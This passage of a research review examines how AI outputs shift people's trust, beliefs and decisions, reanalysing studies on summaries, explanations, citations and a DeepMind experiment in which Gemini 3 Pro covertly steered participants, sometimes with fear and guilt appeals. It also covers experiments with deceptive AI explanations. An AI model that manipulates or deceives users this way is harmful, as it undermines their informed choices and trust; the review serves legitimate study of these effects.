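AI summaries often change the tone of their sources. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models, all small or old by current standards, summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's classification differed from the source's in 21.86% of cases, and in the product reviews the most common change was from positive to neutral. In 5.94% of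 cases, the summary matched the beginning of the source much more closely than the middle. Some of these summaries probably left out something important, so they changed more than emphasis. Citing earlier work on framing, the researchers assumed that the changes would influence readers, but they did not test this.

*Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which people made 2,400 judgements about whether claims were true. Half the claims were false, and each appeared either in its original wording or in one of five other styles, such as emotional or authoritative. People's acceptance of false claims varied with the wording (p = 0.038), but their acceptance of true claims did not vary reliably (p = 0.23). This evidence is fairly weak because the first result only just passes the usual cutoff of 0.05. The effect appeared only among people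 familiar with the topic, so a doctor's knowledge might not protect her. People may also judge a claim to be true without acting on it.

### The most an explanation could be worth

Decision theory can also set a ceiling on how much case-by-case information could improve decisions. Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal user who knows the whole joint distribution, updates her beliefs perfectly and always picks the best action. They calculate her average score twice. The baseline, R∅, is her score when she knows only the overall probabilities and so has to treat every case alike. The benchmark, R_X, is her score when she sees all the features X of each case. The ceiling is the difference between them:

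Δ = R_X − R∅.

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a 15% risk of a clot and half have a 40% risk. A user who can't tell the two groups apart has to treat every patient as having a 27.5% risk. Her best policy is to scan them all, at an average loss of 0.725. The ideal user, who can tell them apart, scans only the patients at 40%, which lowers the average loss to 0.525. The ceiling is therefore 0.20 per patient. If the risks were 40% and 80% instead, both users would scan everyone, and the ceiling would be zero.

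A standard explanation, such as a heatmap of influential words, gives no new information to an ideal user who already sees the features and the model's prediction, because a program computes the explanation from those two things. Real people may still benefit because an explanation can help them extract information from a case that they would otherwise have missed, as Jessica Hullman explains in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* An explanation can also add information when the user lacks some of the relevant inputs, such as when a doctor sees a citation to a trial she has never heard of.

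Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse two experiments. In one, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Their unaided judgements contained enough information to raise accuracy by about 0.1 over the baseline, about a fifth of the ceiling, which implies a ceiling of around 0.5. Showing participants heatmaps of the words that influenced the model raised their accuracy by 0.10, and showing them similar reviews raised it by 0.08. People gained from the explanations, but much less than an ideal user could have gained from the text.

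The same experiment included heatmaps that highlighted words at random. Unlike the real, faithful heatmaps, these are misleading if people take them to show what influenced the model. Accuracy rose by 0.07 with the random heatmaps (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.10) and by 0.10 with the real ones (0.07 to 0.13). The intervals overlap, so the true difference may be even smaller than 0.03. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully. The two kinds of heatmap could still have led people to different answers on individual reviews, because mistakes on different reviews can produce the same average accuracy.

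In the other experiment, participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Most people can already tell whether a review is positive, and Guo and colleagues calculated that most of the explanations added almost no information to participants' own judgements. The original researchers could have predicted the result by doing this calculation beforehand.

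The ceiling does not predict behaviour, and people's gains can exceed it. If doctors in the hospital with risks of 15% and 40% scanned exactly the wrong half of the patients, their average cost would be 1.025. A display that corrected their choices would save 0.50 per patient, which is more than the ceiling of 0.20. Guo and colleagues note that this can happen whenever people start out doing worse than the baseline. The ceiling also does not limit how much worse off an explanation can leave people.

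The ceiling is least informative when users wrongly believe the display. The ideal user knows how often each displayed figure goes with a clot. If the assistant always shows 40% for patients at 15%, she reads 40% as 15% and loses nothing. Real doctors may have no way of knowing this. In the hospital where every patient's risk is either 40% or 80%, the ceiling is zero. But if the screen shows 10% for all of them and the doctors believe it, they scan nobody, and the average cost rises from 0.40 to 1.80 per patient.

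### Google DeepMind's experiment on manipulation

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published an experiment that measured both what an AI model wrote and what people did afterwards. Akbulut and colleagues divided 10,101 participants among nine studies, three in each of three countries. Each participant considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to read static cards. The rest talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. For half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. For the other half, they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

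Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started out neutral or leaning towards the model's goal counted as strengthening their belief if they moved at least half of the remaining distance towards it. Those who started out leaning the other way counted as flipping if they crossed the midpoint.

The researchers then offered each participant two chances to act. In the policy studies, participants could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus of $3, £3 or ₹180. In the finance studies, they could ask to see an adviser and invest an extra bonus in the strategy they had just chosen. In the health studies, they could consult an adviser and give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement. The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

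An AI judge checked the policy conversations for eight kinds of manipulative cue and found at least one in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit instruction and 8.8% without it. The table gives the share of participants with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. The last column shows whether the two AI conditions differed by more than chance would easily explain.

| Domain and outcome | Cards | AI with goal only | AI told to manipulate | AI conditions differ? |
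|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | No |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | No |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | No |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | Yes |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | No |
| Finance: sought adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | No |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | No |
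| Health: preference strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | Yes |
| Health: preference flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | Yes |
| Health: sought adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | No |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | No |

The model used cues more than three times as often under explicit instruction, but none of the six actions differed reliably. Only 3 of the 12 outcomes did, and all three were beliefs or preferences. Explicit instruction may still have a small effect on actions, because the unrounded rates of all six were slightly higher under it. With about 1,200 people in each policy group, the counts can't rule out an increase of around 5 percentage points in petition signing or 3 in donations.

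The exceptions in finance and health are hard to attribute to the cues, because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where none of the four outcomes differed. In health, the explicit instruction also seems to have made the conversations better overall. Health participants rated the model's helpfulness at 3.16 out of 5 with the instruction and 2.71 without it, while in policy the two ratings were almost identical. A model that seems more helpful might well be more persuasive even if it uses no more cues.

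Compared with reading the cards, talking to the model did change some actions, with more people signing the petition and more investing their bonus. However, the cards also favoured one option, so the comparison shows how much a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, not how either compares with a balanced account. The cards also differed between domains. In health they took the form of reviews from a focus group, and they strengthened preferences more often than the model did when it had only its goal. Investing the bonus is also an ambiguous outcome, because the money went into whatever strategy the participant had chosen, including one the model had argued against.

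Differences in belief also did not match differences in action between countries. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were less likely than British and American ones to strengthen their beliefs, but more likely to commit to an action or give up money.

The researchers also compared the cues with the outcomes in individual conversations. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Disparaging an outside group, and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant, correlated with more change in beliefs. The researchers did not assign these cues at random, so the correlations don't show what effect the cues had. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not adjust for the number of correlations they tested, and they had to revise the results after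 finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

The cue counts are uncertain for borderline responses. The AI judge agreed with experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set of responses that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. The cue rates also seem to depend on who the model is talking to. When another AI model played the participant, they rose to 64.5% with explicit instruction and 22.3% without it.

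A manipulative cue is also different from misrepresented evidence. Akbulut and colleagues treat manipulation as a harm in itself, separate from any bad outcome, and most of their eight cues are forms of pressure. An assistant could appeal to a doctor's fear of missing a clot while reporting the 15% risk accurately, or tell her the risk was 40% without using any of the eight cues. The funds and supplements in the experiment were fictitious, so there were no real results to score participants' choices against. The experiment could therefore detect changed decisions but could not measure decision loss.

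## Trust ratings and proxy tasks

Google DeepMind's researchers had to invent petitions, investment funds and supplement trials to see what people would do after talking to an AI model. It is far easier to ask people how much they trust an output. A trust rating takes one question and a few seconds, and researchers can collect it even when nobody knows the right answer. They can also use a proxy task, an easier task that replaces the real decision. In forward simulation, a common proxy task, people predict what the AI will answer. In the clot case, a researcher could ask doctors to rate their trust in the assistant out of 7, or to predict whether it would recommend a scan for the next patient. Neither would require real patients or follow-up.

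Trust ratings and proxy tasks can substitute for measuring decisions only if a display that changes the rating or proxy score also changes what people choose, in the same direction. This may not hold for ratings. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. It cites earlier findings that people may accept advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. Ratings also can't capture influence that people are unaware of, and people tend to underestimate how much AI summaries influence them.

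### An early test with plates of food

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared trust ratings and proxy tasks with a real decision. They showed people 24 photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, answered the same question and gave one of two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals the AI treated as similar. The other listed the main ingredients it had recognised. Each participant saw one kind for 12 meals and the other for the remaining 12.

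In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content of each meal and predicted what the AI would say. In the real task, 65 people saw the AI's answer with an explanation and then gave their own answer. Another 19 saw the AI's answer without an explanation, and 18 had no AI. Trust ratings ran from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: trust in the AI | 3.55 | 3.40 |
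| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: trust in the AI | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: correct answers when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People predicting the AI's answers trusted it more when it showed similar meals, while people judging the food themselves trusted it more when it listed ingredients. But the people judging the food also accepted the AI's mistakes more often when it listed ingredients, so a designer who chose the explanation with the higher trust rating on the real task would have chosen the one that produced more overreliance. The prediction scores would not have helped the designer see this, because they were almost identical for the two explanations, even on questions where the explanation itself was wrong.

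Because the AI was right on 18 of the 24 questions, overall accuracy on the real task did not differ reliably between the two explanations. Trust and accuracy did rise together when Buçinca and colleagues compared explanations of either kind with none, trust from 3.17 to 3.56 and accuracy from 68% to 74%. The evidence for the accuracy gain is fairly weak, because the statistical test treated about 2,000 answers as independent when only 84 people had given them. The reversal in trust and the difference in accepted mistakes are firmer, because they rest on comparisons within the same people and the researchers found the same pattern of significant results when they repeated both experiments.

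The researchers argue that a proxy task forces people to study the display. People have to look at the AI's explanation to predict its answer, but someone judging a meal can glance at the recommendation and move on. Participants in the proxy task said that the ingredient lists took more thought, and people doing the real task could skip that effort. The researchers then had 11 other people do the real task while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the similar meals, as people in the proxy task had, perhaps because talking made them attend to the explanations. But most of the 11 were graduate students, which may also explain the result. The two online tasks also differed in information as well as attention, since only people in the proxy task knew the true fat content.

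*Does Explanation Correctness Matter* (2026) defends forward simulation as a minimal requirement, arguing that if an explanation can't help people predict the AI in a simple setting, it is unlikely to improve their decisions. The paper uses a task with two categories, so guessing gives 50%, and acknowledges that the results may not carry over to how well people and AI perform together. Forward simulation is a sensible way to screen out useless explanations, but a display can change decisions without improving them. A doctor who can't predict what the assistant will say about the next patient may still order a scan for this one because the screen shows 40%. A misleading display that fails a proxy task may therefore still do harm.

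### Trust in answers with faulty support

Citations are convenient for experiments on trust because a researcher can swap a relevant link for an irrelevant one without changing the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, answers had zero, one or five citations. The citations were either the top search results for the answer or links taken at random from other participants' questions. Trust averaged 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five.

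In an analysis that adjusted for demographics, having citations raised trust by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, and random citations scored 0.27 points below valid ones. Random citations therefore scored about 0.13 points higher than no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but this difference is very small. They report no direct test of it across all the answers, and their analysis treats about 3,000 ratings as independent although they came from 303 people.

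The penalty for random citations is also hard to interpret. Each citation appeared as a bare number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over it. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). When they didn't, a random citation looked exactly like a valid one. If participants checked random citations about as often as valid ones, ratings of the checked answers would have had to fall by an average of nearly three points to lower the overall average by 0.27. But the checked answers with random citations still averaged 7.55, so much of the penalty probably reflects differences between the people in the two groups.

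The firmer findings are that citations raised trust and that few people checked where they led. Checking was also associated with lower trust. The researchers think distrust prompts people to check, which is consistent with ratings not falling on the questions that followed a check. But participants chose when to check, so the data can't show whether the distrust or the checking came first. Participants also didn't have to use the answers for anything, so the study can't show whether citations change decisions.

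Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested several designs of AI search page on 4,927 people representative of US adults. Participants read answers to nine queries on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccine schedules, and rated them on a five-item trust scale. Adding references raised both trust and willingness to share the answer with a friend, and the increase was no smaller when the references were invalid. The ratings therefore gave no sign that people noticed the invalid references, though some may have noticed and not cared. The effect on trust varied by subject and was significant for only three of the nine queries.

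This experiment also recorded behaviour. References raised trust, and people who saw them spent more time on the page. Colouring the text to show how certain the AI was lowered trust, and people spent less time. Across participants, however, those who trusted the AI results more clicked on them more and spent less time on them, which might suggest that trust makes people less careful. A researcher who used that relation between trust and time to predict the effect of either design would have got the direction wrong. References may add time because they give people something to click, which is a way for a design to change behaviour other than through trust.

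Fan and colleagues' near-equal ratings for right and wrong answers also need careful interpretation. Each participant rated 40 answers, 30 of them wrong. The near-equal averages come only from the roughly 65% of cases in which participants credited the explanation. When they credited their own knowledge, right answers averaged 5.76 and wrong ones 4.47. Sorting the cases this way could itself make the first two averages similar, because people who spot a wrong answer will often credit their own knowledge, and this removes from the explanation group many cases in which the explanation failed to persuade.

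Trust in wrong answers also varied with difficulty, averaging 4.73 out of 7 on hard questions and about a point less on easy ones, so people's trust in persuasive explanations depended partly on what they knew. The researchers treat high trust in a wrong answer as equivalent to a successful attack, but they did not ask participants to choose an answer. A participant could give a wrong answer a trust rating of 4 and still have picked the right one if asked.

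### What people notice and what they trust

A missing step in an argument may be harder to spot than a bad link. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) gave each of 800 participants an image, a short scenario, an AI verdict on whether it was morally acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some participants got sound reasoning. Others got reasoning from which the researchers had removed a necessary step, or to which they had added a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

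| Reasoning shown | Participants who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step omitted | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction added | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail added | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Only 39.4% of participants reported an error when a step was missing, and some of them may have been guessing, since 15.5% reported an error in sound reasoning. Omissions were also the most common fault the researchers found in unaltered reasoning from six models. For a doctor, the equivalent would be a summary that leaves out the negative D-dimer. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state, but a doctor can't assume that a missing test result is obvious.

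Trust fell when the reasoning was faulty, so the ratings partly reflected its quality, but the drop was mainly among participants who noticed the error. Those who reported it gave an average trust rating of 1.99, while those who missed it gave 3.12, close to the 3.23 for sound reasoning.

Trust correlated even more strongly with agreement with the verdict, at 0.82. Part of this may be an artefact, because each participant gave both ratings on the same scale, one straight after the other. But it fits a concern in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) that people may put high trust in a system that agrees with them without properly assessing its advice. On moral questions especially, a trust rating may largely reflect whether the person already shared the AI's opinion. In that case, the person might have reached the same verdict without the display.

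The researchers also varied how confident the reasoning sounded. When it used phrases such as "without doubt", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for the original wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Average trust was 2.70 for both the confident and the original wording, so trust ratings alone would have shown no effect of a confident tone. These percentages seem to include participants who saw sound reasoning, so a confident tone may have made people less willing to report any error, real or not.

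Asking people whether there is an error also prompts them to look for one, so readers in ordinary use may notice even fewer errors. Readers who miss an error may still not act on the faulty reasoning, and Park and colleagues say they did not measure consequential decisions.

### When trust and reliance come apart

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) measured trust and behaviour in the same people. Twenty-six researchers and engineers at NASA edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars missions. Participants could question the model about the papers as they worked. They had ordinary source citations for one draft and the PaperTrail interface for the other. The interface shows which claims in the model's answers match claims in the papers, and which relevant claims the answers left out.

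Trust in the model averaged 4.22 out of 7 with citations and 3.68 with PaperTrail (p = 0.015). The researchers measured reliance by the similarity between the original draft and the edited version, where 1 means no edits. Similarity averaged 0.73 with citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail (p = 0.31). The extra information lowered participants' trust in the model, but there was no sign that they rewrote more of its text.

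This is weak evidence that reliance stayed the same. The study had only 26 participants and their scores varied widely, so it could easily have missed a true change of 0.1 in either direction. Participants were advised to finish each task in about 20 minutes, and the system was slow. One participant wrote that they depended on the AI more because time was short. Participants also rated PaperTrail as harder to use. The amount of editing is also an imperfect sign of reliance, because someone who checks a draft carefully and finds it correct will leave it alone.

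The correlation between trust and reliance was 0.57 with citations and 0.06 with PaperTrail. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that PaperTrail may have broken the link between trust and reliance. But with 26 people, the first correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.8 and the second from about −0.3 to 0.4, so the true values may not differ by much.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) looked at automation more broadly, reviewing studies that measured both people's trust in a system and their dependence on it (the paper's term for reliance). On average, the correlation between the two across people was quite low. In experiments that made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. The change in ratings in these experiments therefore matched the direction of the change in behaviour but exaggerated its size.

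Observing people's behavior can also show how they check an AI's claims, which trust ratings don't measure. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) had non-experts judge factual claims with advice from an AI system and let them inspect the evidence behind that advice. Participants used the evidence in every condition, but less often when the AI explained its advice in ordinary sentences. They still used it when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. People may therefore be less likely to open the evidence that would expose a misleading explanation if the explanation looks complete.

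People can even rely more on a source they trust less. *Do We Know What They Know We Know* (2026) reports that students trusted AI less than human experts but relied on it more, and suggests that social barriers kept them from using the experts. This finding comes from interviews and think-aloud sessions, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is. In another setting, a doctor on a night shift might follow an AI assistant she doesn't much trust because the colleague she does trust is asleep.

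Simple arithmetic shows how decisions and trust can change separately. Suppose a doctor's own estimate of the risk is 15%, and her trust in the assistant determines how far she moves towards the figure it displays:

new estimate = 15% + w × (displayed figure − 15%),

where w is 0 if she ignores the assistant and 1 if she accepts its figure completely. As in the earlier example, she orders a scan if her estimate is above 25%.

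| Trust (w) | Displayed figure | New estimate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40% | 35% | Scan |
| 0.5 | 40% | 27.5% | Scan |
| 0.5 | 15% | 15% | Don't scan |

If her trust in the assistant falls, so that w drops from 0.8 to 0.5, she still orders the scan. If w stays at 0.5 and the display is corrected from 40% to 15%, she no longer orders it, even though her trust hasn't changed.

Equal trust in a misleading display and a faithful one is therefore no evidence that the misleading one is harmless. A false figure affects people most when they trust it as much as a true one. The similar ratings for valid and invalid references, or for right and wrong answers, are worrying because they suggest that people would not have discounted the bad evidence when making a decision. But the ratings can't show how many decisions would have changed, since that also depends on people's prior beliefs and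 their thresholds for acting.

### When a rating is the right outcome

Trust still matters for reasons that an experiment on a single decision would miss. The review *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* calls trust crucial for the adoption of automation and notes that a lack of it can reduce reliance. Li and Aral add that people who distrust an AI system will give less and worse feedback to the developers who could improve it. An experiment that shows a doctor a figure can measure what she does with it, but not whether she would still use the assistant next month. If she has caught it inflating risks, she may stop using it and lose the benefit of its accurate figures too.

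A trust rating is a reasonable early sign of adoption, especially before a product is on sale, when there is no use to observe yet. Once the assistant is in the hospital, records of who opens it are better evidence. The student interviews are a reason for caution about ratings here too, since people may keep using a system they say they distrust.

If the claim is about trust itself, a rating is the right outcome to measure. A hospital that wants to know whether patients are comfortable with AI-written letters should ask them. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied what makes an answer seem trustworthy by having 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers in which one was of higher quality. Workers chose the better answer as the more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. When they then saw the same pairs with truthful explanations, for example that the weaker answer had no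 traceable source, they chose the better answer in 165 of 300.

The explanations clearly helped, although the workers may have guessed what the researchers expected when they saw the same pair again with a warning. In 135 comparisons, they still did not prefer the better answer. According to their comments, they often favoured the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Łajewska and Balog could establish this finding about trust without observing any decisions, but they would have needed to observe decisions to claim that the explanations led people to act on better information.

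Trust ratings can also help explain a recorded decision. Suppose doctors who see an assistant's figure of 40% order no more scans than doctors who see 15%. If they report very low trust in the assistant, they may have discounted its figure. If they report high trust, they may not have read the figure, or their thresholds for ordering a scan may have been below 15% or above 40%, so either figure would have led to the same decision.

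## Randomised experiments with lay participants

Many researchers who randomise what participants see from an AI system start with members of the public, who are easier to recruit than doctors. Participants have judged headlines, buildings, logic puzzles, exam answers, health controversies and household products after an AI system showed them wrong explanations or one-sided summaries. They reported only their beliefs or intentions in some experiments and chose an answer in others.

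### False explanations of headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 589 people judge news headlines and 610 judge trivia. Each person rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system, and could then revise the rating. Participants were randomly assigned to receive either a verdict alone (true or false) or a verdict with an explanation written by GPT-3. Everyone received some honest feedback and some deceptive feedback, which called true statements false and false statements true.

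The table shows average belief in the headlines after feedback, calculated from the published regression coefficients.

| Headline | Feedback | Verdict only | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Honest | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | Deceptive | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | Honest | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | Deceptive | 2.61 | 2.36 |

With explanations, belief in false headlines was 1.03 points higher after deceptive feedback than after honest feedback, and belief in true headlines was 1.41 points lower. Most of this effect came from the wrong verdict itself, which produced differences of 0.71 and 1.01 points without any explanation. Adding a deceptive explanation to the wrong verdict moved belief by only another 0.25 points in each case. For trivia, a wrong verdict alone shifted belief by 1.19 and 1.38 points, and explanations had no significant additional effect. If the same holds for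 the clot assistant, its 40% figure would have much more influence than the reasons it gives.

The paper reports that explanations had a larger added effect on true headlines, a drop of 0.72 points in belief. That coefficient is the difference between the explanations' added effects on true and false headlines, so it overstates their effect on belief in true headlines.

The title's claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs more often than honest ones is based on how far people revised their ratings. Revisions were 0.29 to 0.40 points larger after deceptive feedback. The researchers did not preregister this test, and the difference may reflect how far each rating could still move on the scale. Someone who has already rated a true headline 4.5 can go up by at most half a point after honest feedback, but down by as much as 3.5 points after deceptive feedback.

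Danry and colleagues also examined logical validity. An explanation is valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true, so a false explanation can still be valid. For example, "Nobody under 50 gets blood clots, and this patient is 40" is a valid argument against a clot, whereas "This patient is 40" alone is invalid even if true. Belief in false headlines was reportedly 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid (p = 0.02), with no reliable difference for true headlines or trivia.

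This evidence is weaker than the rest. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations supported different headlines, and some headlines may have been easier to believe. The size of the difference is also unclear. According to the text, the analysis covered only ratings made with an explanation, but the results table lists all 11,780 headline ratings, about half of which were made without one. The researchers recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments, which would not protect them against a valid argument with a false premise.

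People who described themselves as knowledgeable about a headline were no better protected against deceptive explanations, and they believed false headlines slightly more when such an explanation came with them. However, participants rated their knowledge after seeing the feedback, so a plausible explanation may have made them feel knowledgeable. People who trusted AI more were more easily swayed by a wrong verdict without an explanation, but trust did not predict how much adding an explanation increased the effect. These results concern only belief, because participants did not have to act on their answers.

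### Correct advice with wrong explanations

Researchers can isolate the effect of an explanation by keeping the advice correct and changing only the explanation. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, did this with 160 people who had to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants first classified 6 buildings alone, then 12 with whatever help their group received, then 6 more alone. The AI always named the right style, but the wrong explanations described features that did not fit it. Each correct answer earned a 4 pence bonus.

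| Help received (40 people each) | Correct with help | Correct afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice with a correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice with a wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

While they had the AI's help, people with wrong explanations scored 6.5 percentage points lower than people with correct ones (p = 0.021). The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 12 points. This is a decision effect, because people chose differently when only the explanation changed. There was also a small decision loss, since people with wrong explanations misclassified on average about 0.8 more buildings out of 12, which cost them about 3 pence.

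Anyone who always followed the advice would have scored 100%, so the wrong explanations can only have lowered scores by leading people to reject correct advice. Participants could open a description of each style while they worked, and some may have noticed that the explanation didn't match the description. The paper interprets the extra rejections as overreliance on the AI, but rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

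Compared with advice alone, wrong explanations lowered accuracy by 1.9 points (p = 0.29). With 40 people in each group, the true difference could be anything from about 9 points worse to 5 points better. The 6.5-point difference is relevant to a developer who could correct the explanations. If a developer can only remove them, the relevant difference is 1.9 points, which gives little reason to remove them.

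The effect on later performance is less certain. Once the AI was removed, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 9.2 points lower than people who had seen correct ones (p = 0.085). Spitzer and colleagues call this difference significant, using a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. People who had seen wrong explanations still did better than people who had never had help. However, their descriptions of the three styles, as scored by a language model, were poorer than those of people who had received advice alone (p = 0.046). Some may have learned wrong reasons for right answers, which a study would have missed if it had stopped when the AI's help ended.

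In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 logic puzzles to 22 master's students in AI, who were not typical lay people. An imitation of ChatGPT suggested and explained an answer to each puzzle, and the students then picked one of four options. The suggested answer was correct for 13 puzzles, of which 7 came with good explanations and 6 with misleading ones. In one puzzle, the AI correctly said to discard the word "flowers", but explained that the other words were colours, when they were names of flowers.

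Students were much less accurate on the puzzles with misleading explanations (p < 0.001). But the researchers do not describe assigning explanations to puzzles at random, so the puzzles themselves may have caused some of the difference. They say that the puzzles with misleading explanations were easier, which would suggest that the true effect was even larger, but puzzles can also differ in other ways, such as how tempting their wrong options are. The researchers also placed nine of the puzzles with correct advice at the start of the session to build trust, so the students may have been fresher when they did those.

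Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the explanations satisfied the students, who then didn't check the advice. But a student who accepted correct advice without checking it would have got the puzzle right, so the errors must have come from students who rejected the advice and chose a different answer. The students were about as confident with either kind of explanation (p = 0.086), and the researchers take this as a sign that the students hadn't noticed anything wrong. But a student who noticed a bad explanation and worked out another answer could have been just as confident.

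These two studies suggest an easily overlooked harm, which is that a false reason can lead people to reject correct advice. Suppose the clot assistant rightly recommends a scan for a patient at 40% risk but cites an earlier clot that the patient never had. A doctor who spots the mistake may dismiss the recommendation too, leaving the patient without a scan.

### One-sided summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested one-sided AI summaries by showing 2,004 US adults mock search pages about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page listed 12 results, four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. The researchers randomly assigned people to see a summary that mentioned only benefits, one that mentioned only harms, or no summary. Participants then answered questions on six-point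 scales.

| Outcome | Benefits only, compared with no summary | Harms only, compared with no summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention, such as to drink raw milk | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Views on policy | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

Attitudes moved by almost the same amount in opposite directions, which suggests that the summary's slant mattered, not just its presence. Intentions and policy views moved reliably only after summaries of harms. The policy questions measured support for restrictions, and scores fell after people read about harms. Xu and colleagues count this as agreement with the summary, which makes sense only if they reversed the scores.

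The experiment had no balanced summary, so it did not compare a slanted summary with a faithful one.

*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that comparison in its product-review experiment. The researchers took Amazon's AI summaries of reviews for a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and bin bags, and made a second version of each by reversing its judgements, so that "easy to set up" became "hard to set up". Both versions therefore covered the same features. Each of the 278 participants saw all four products in three stages, beginning with the seller's description. Half then saw the summary followed by four customer reviews, and the other half saw the reviews first. After each stage, participants rated the product and how likely they would be to buy it for a friend, both from 1 to 5.

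The summary affected purchase intent much more when people saw it before the reviews than after. According to the regression coefficients, a negative summary shown before the reviews lowered purchase intent by about 1.35 points and a positive one raised it by 0.30, a gap of about 1.65 points. When the summary came after the reviews, the gap was only about 0.76. The positive summaries may have had less effect than the negative ones because the seller's description had already made the product sound good.

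Reviews had about the same influence in either position. When a summary and the reviews disagreed, the reviews moved purchase intent roughly twice as far as the summary did, so reading them can undo much of a misleading summary's influence. But Amazon puts the summary before the reviews, and a shopper who reads only the summary won't see the reviews that contradict it. Xu and colleagues also found that summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than those in the middle, but they found no reliable effect of position on intentions or policy views.

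Wang and colleagues also asked participants to rank the sources by helpfulness. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked the reviews as more helpful even though the summary had moved their ratings more. The reverse happened in only about 5% of cases. The researchers conclude that people underestimate how much summaries influence them. That may well be true, but a source can influence someone without seeming helpful, and participants did not say which source had changed their minds. Some of the mismatches may also reflect the order in which people saw the sources, since summaries had much more influence when they came first.

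Neither experiment observed an actual choice, since nobody bought a camera and the friend was hypothetical. In Google DeepMind's experiment, beliefs differed but actions did not reliably differ, so a shop can't use a 1.65-point shift in purchase intent to predict how many sales a misleading summary would win or lose.

### Accepting wrong answers

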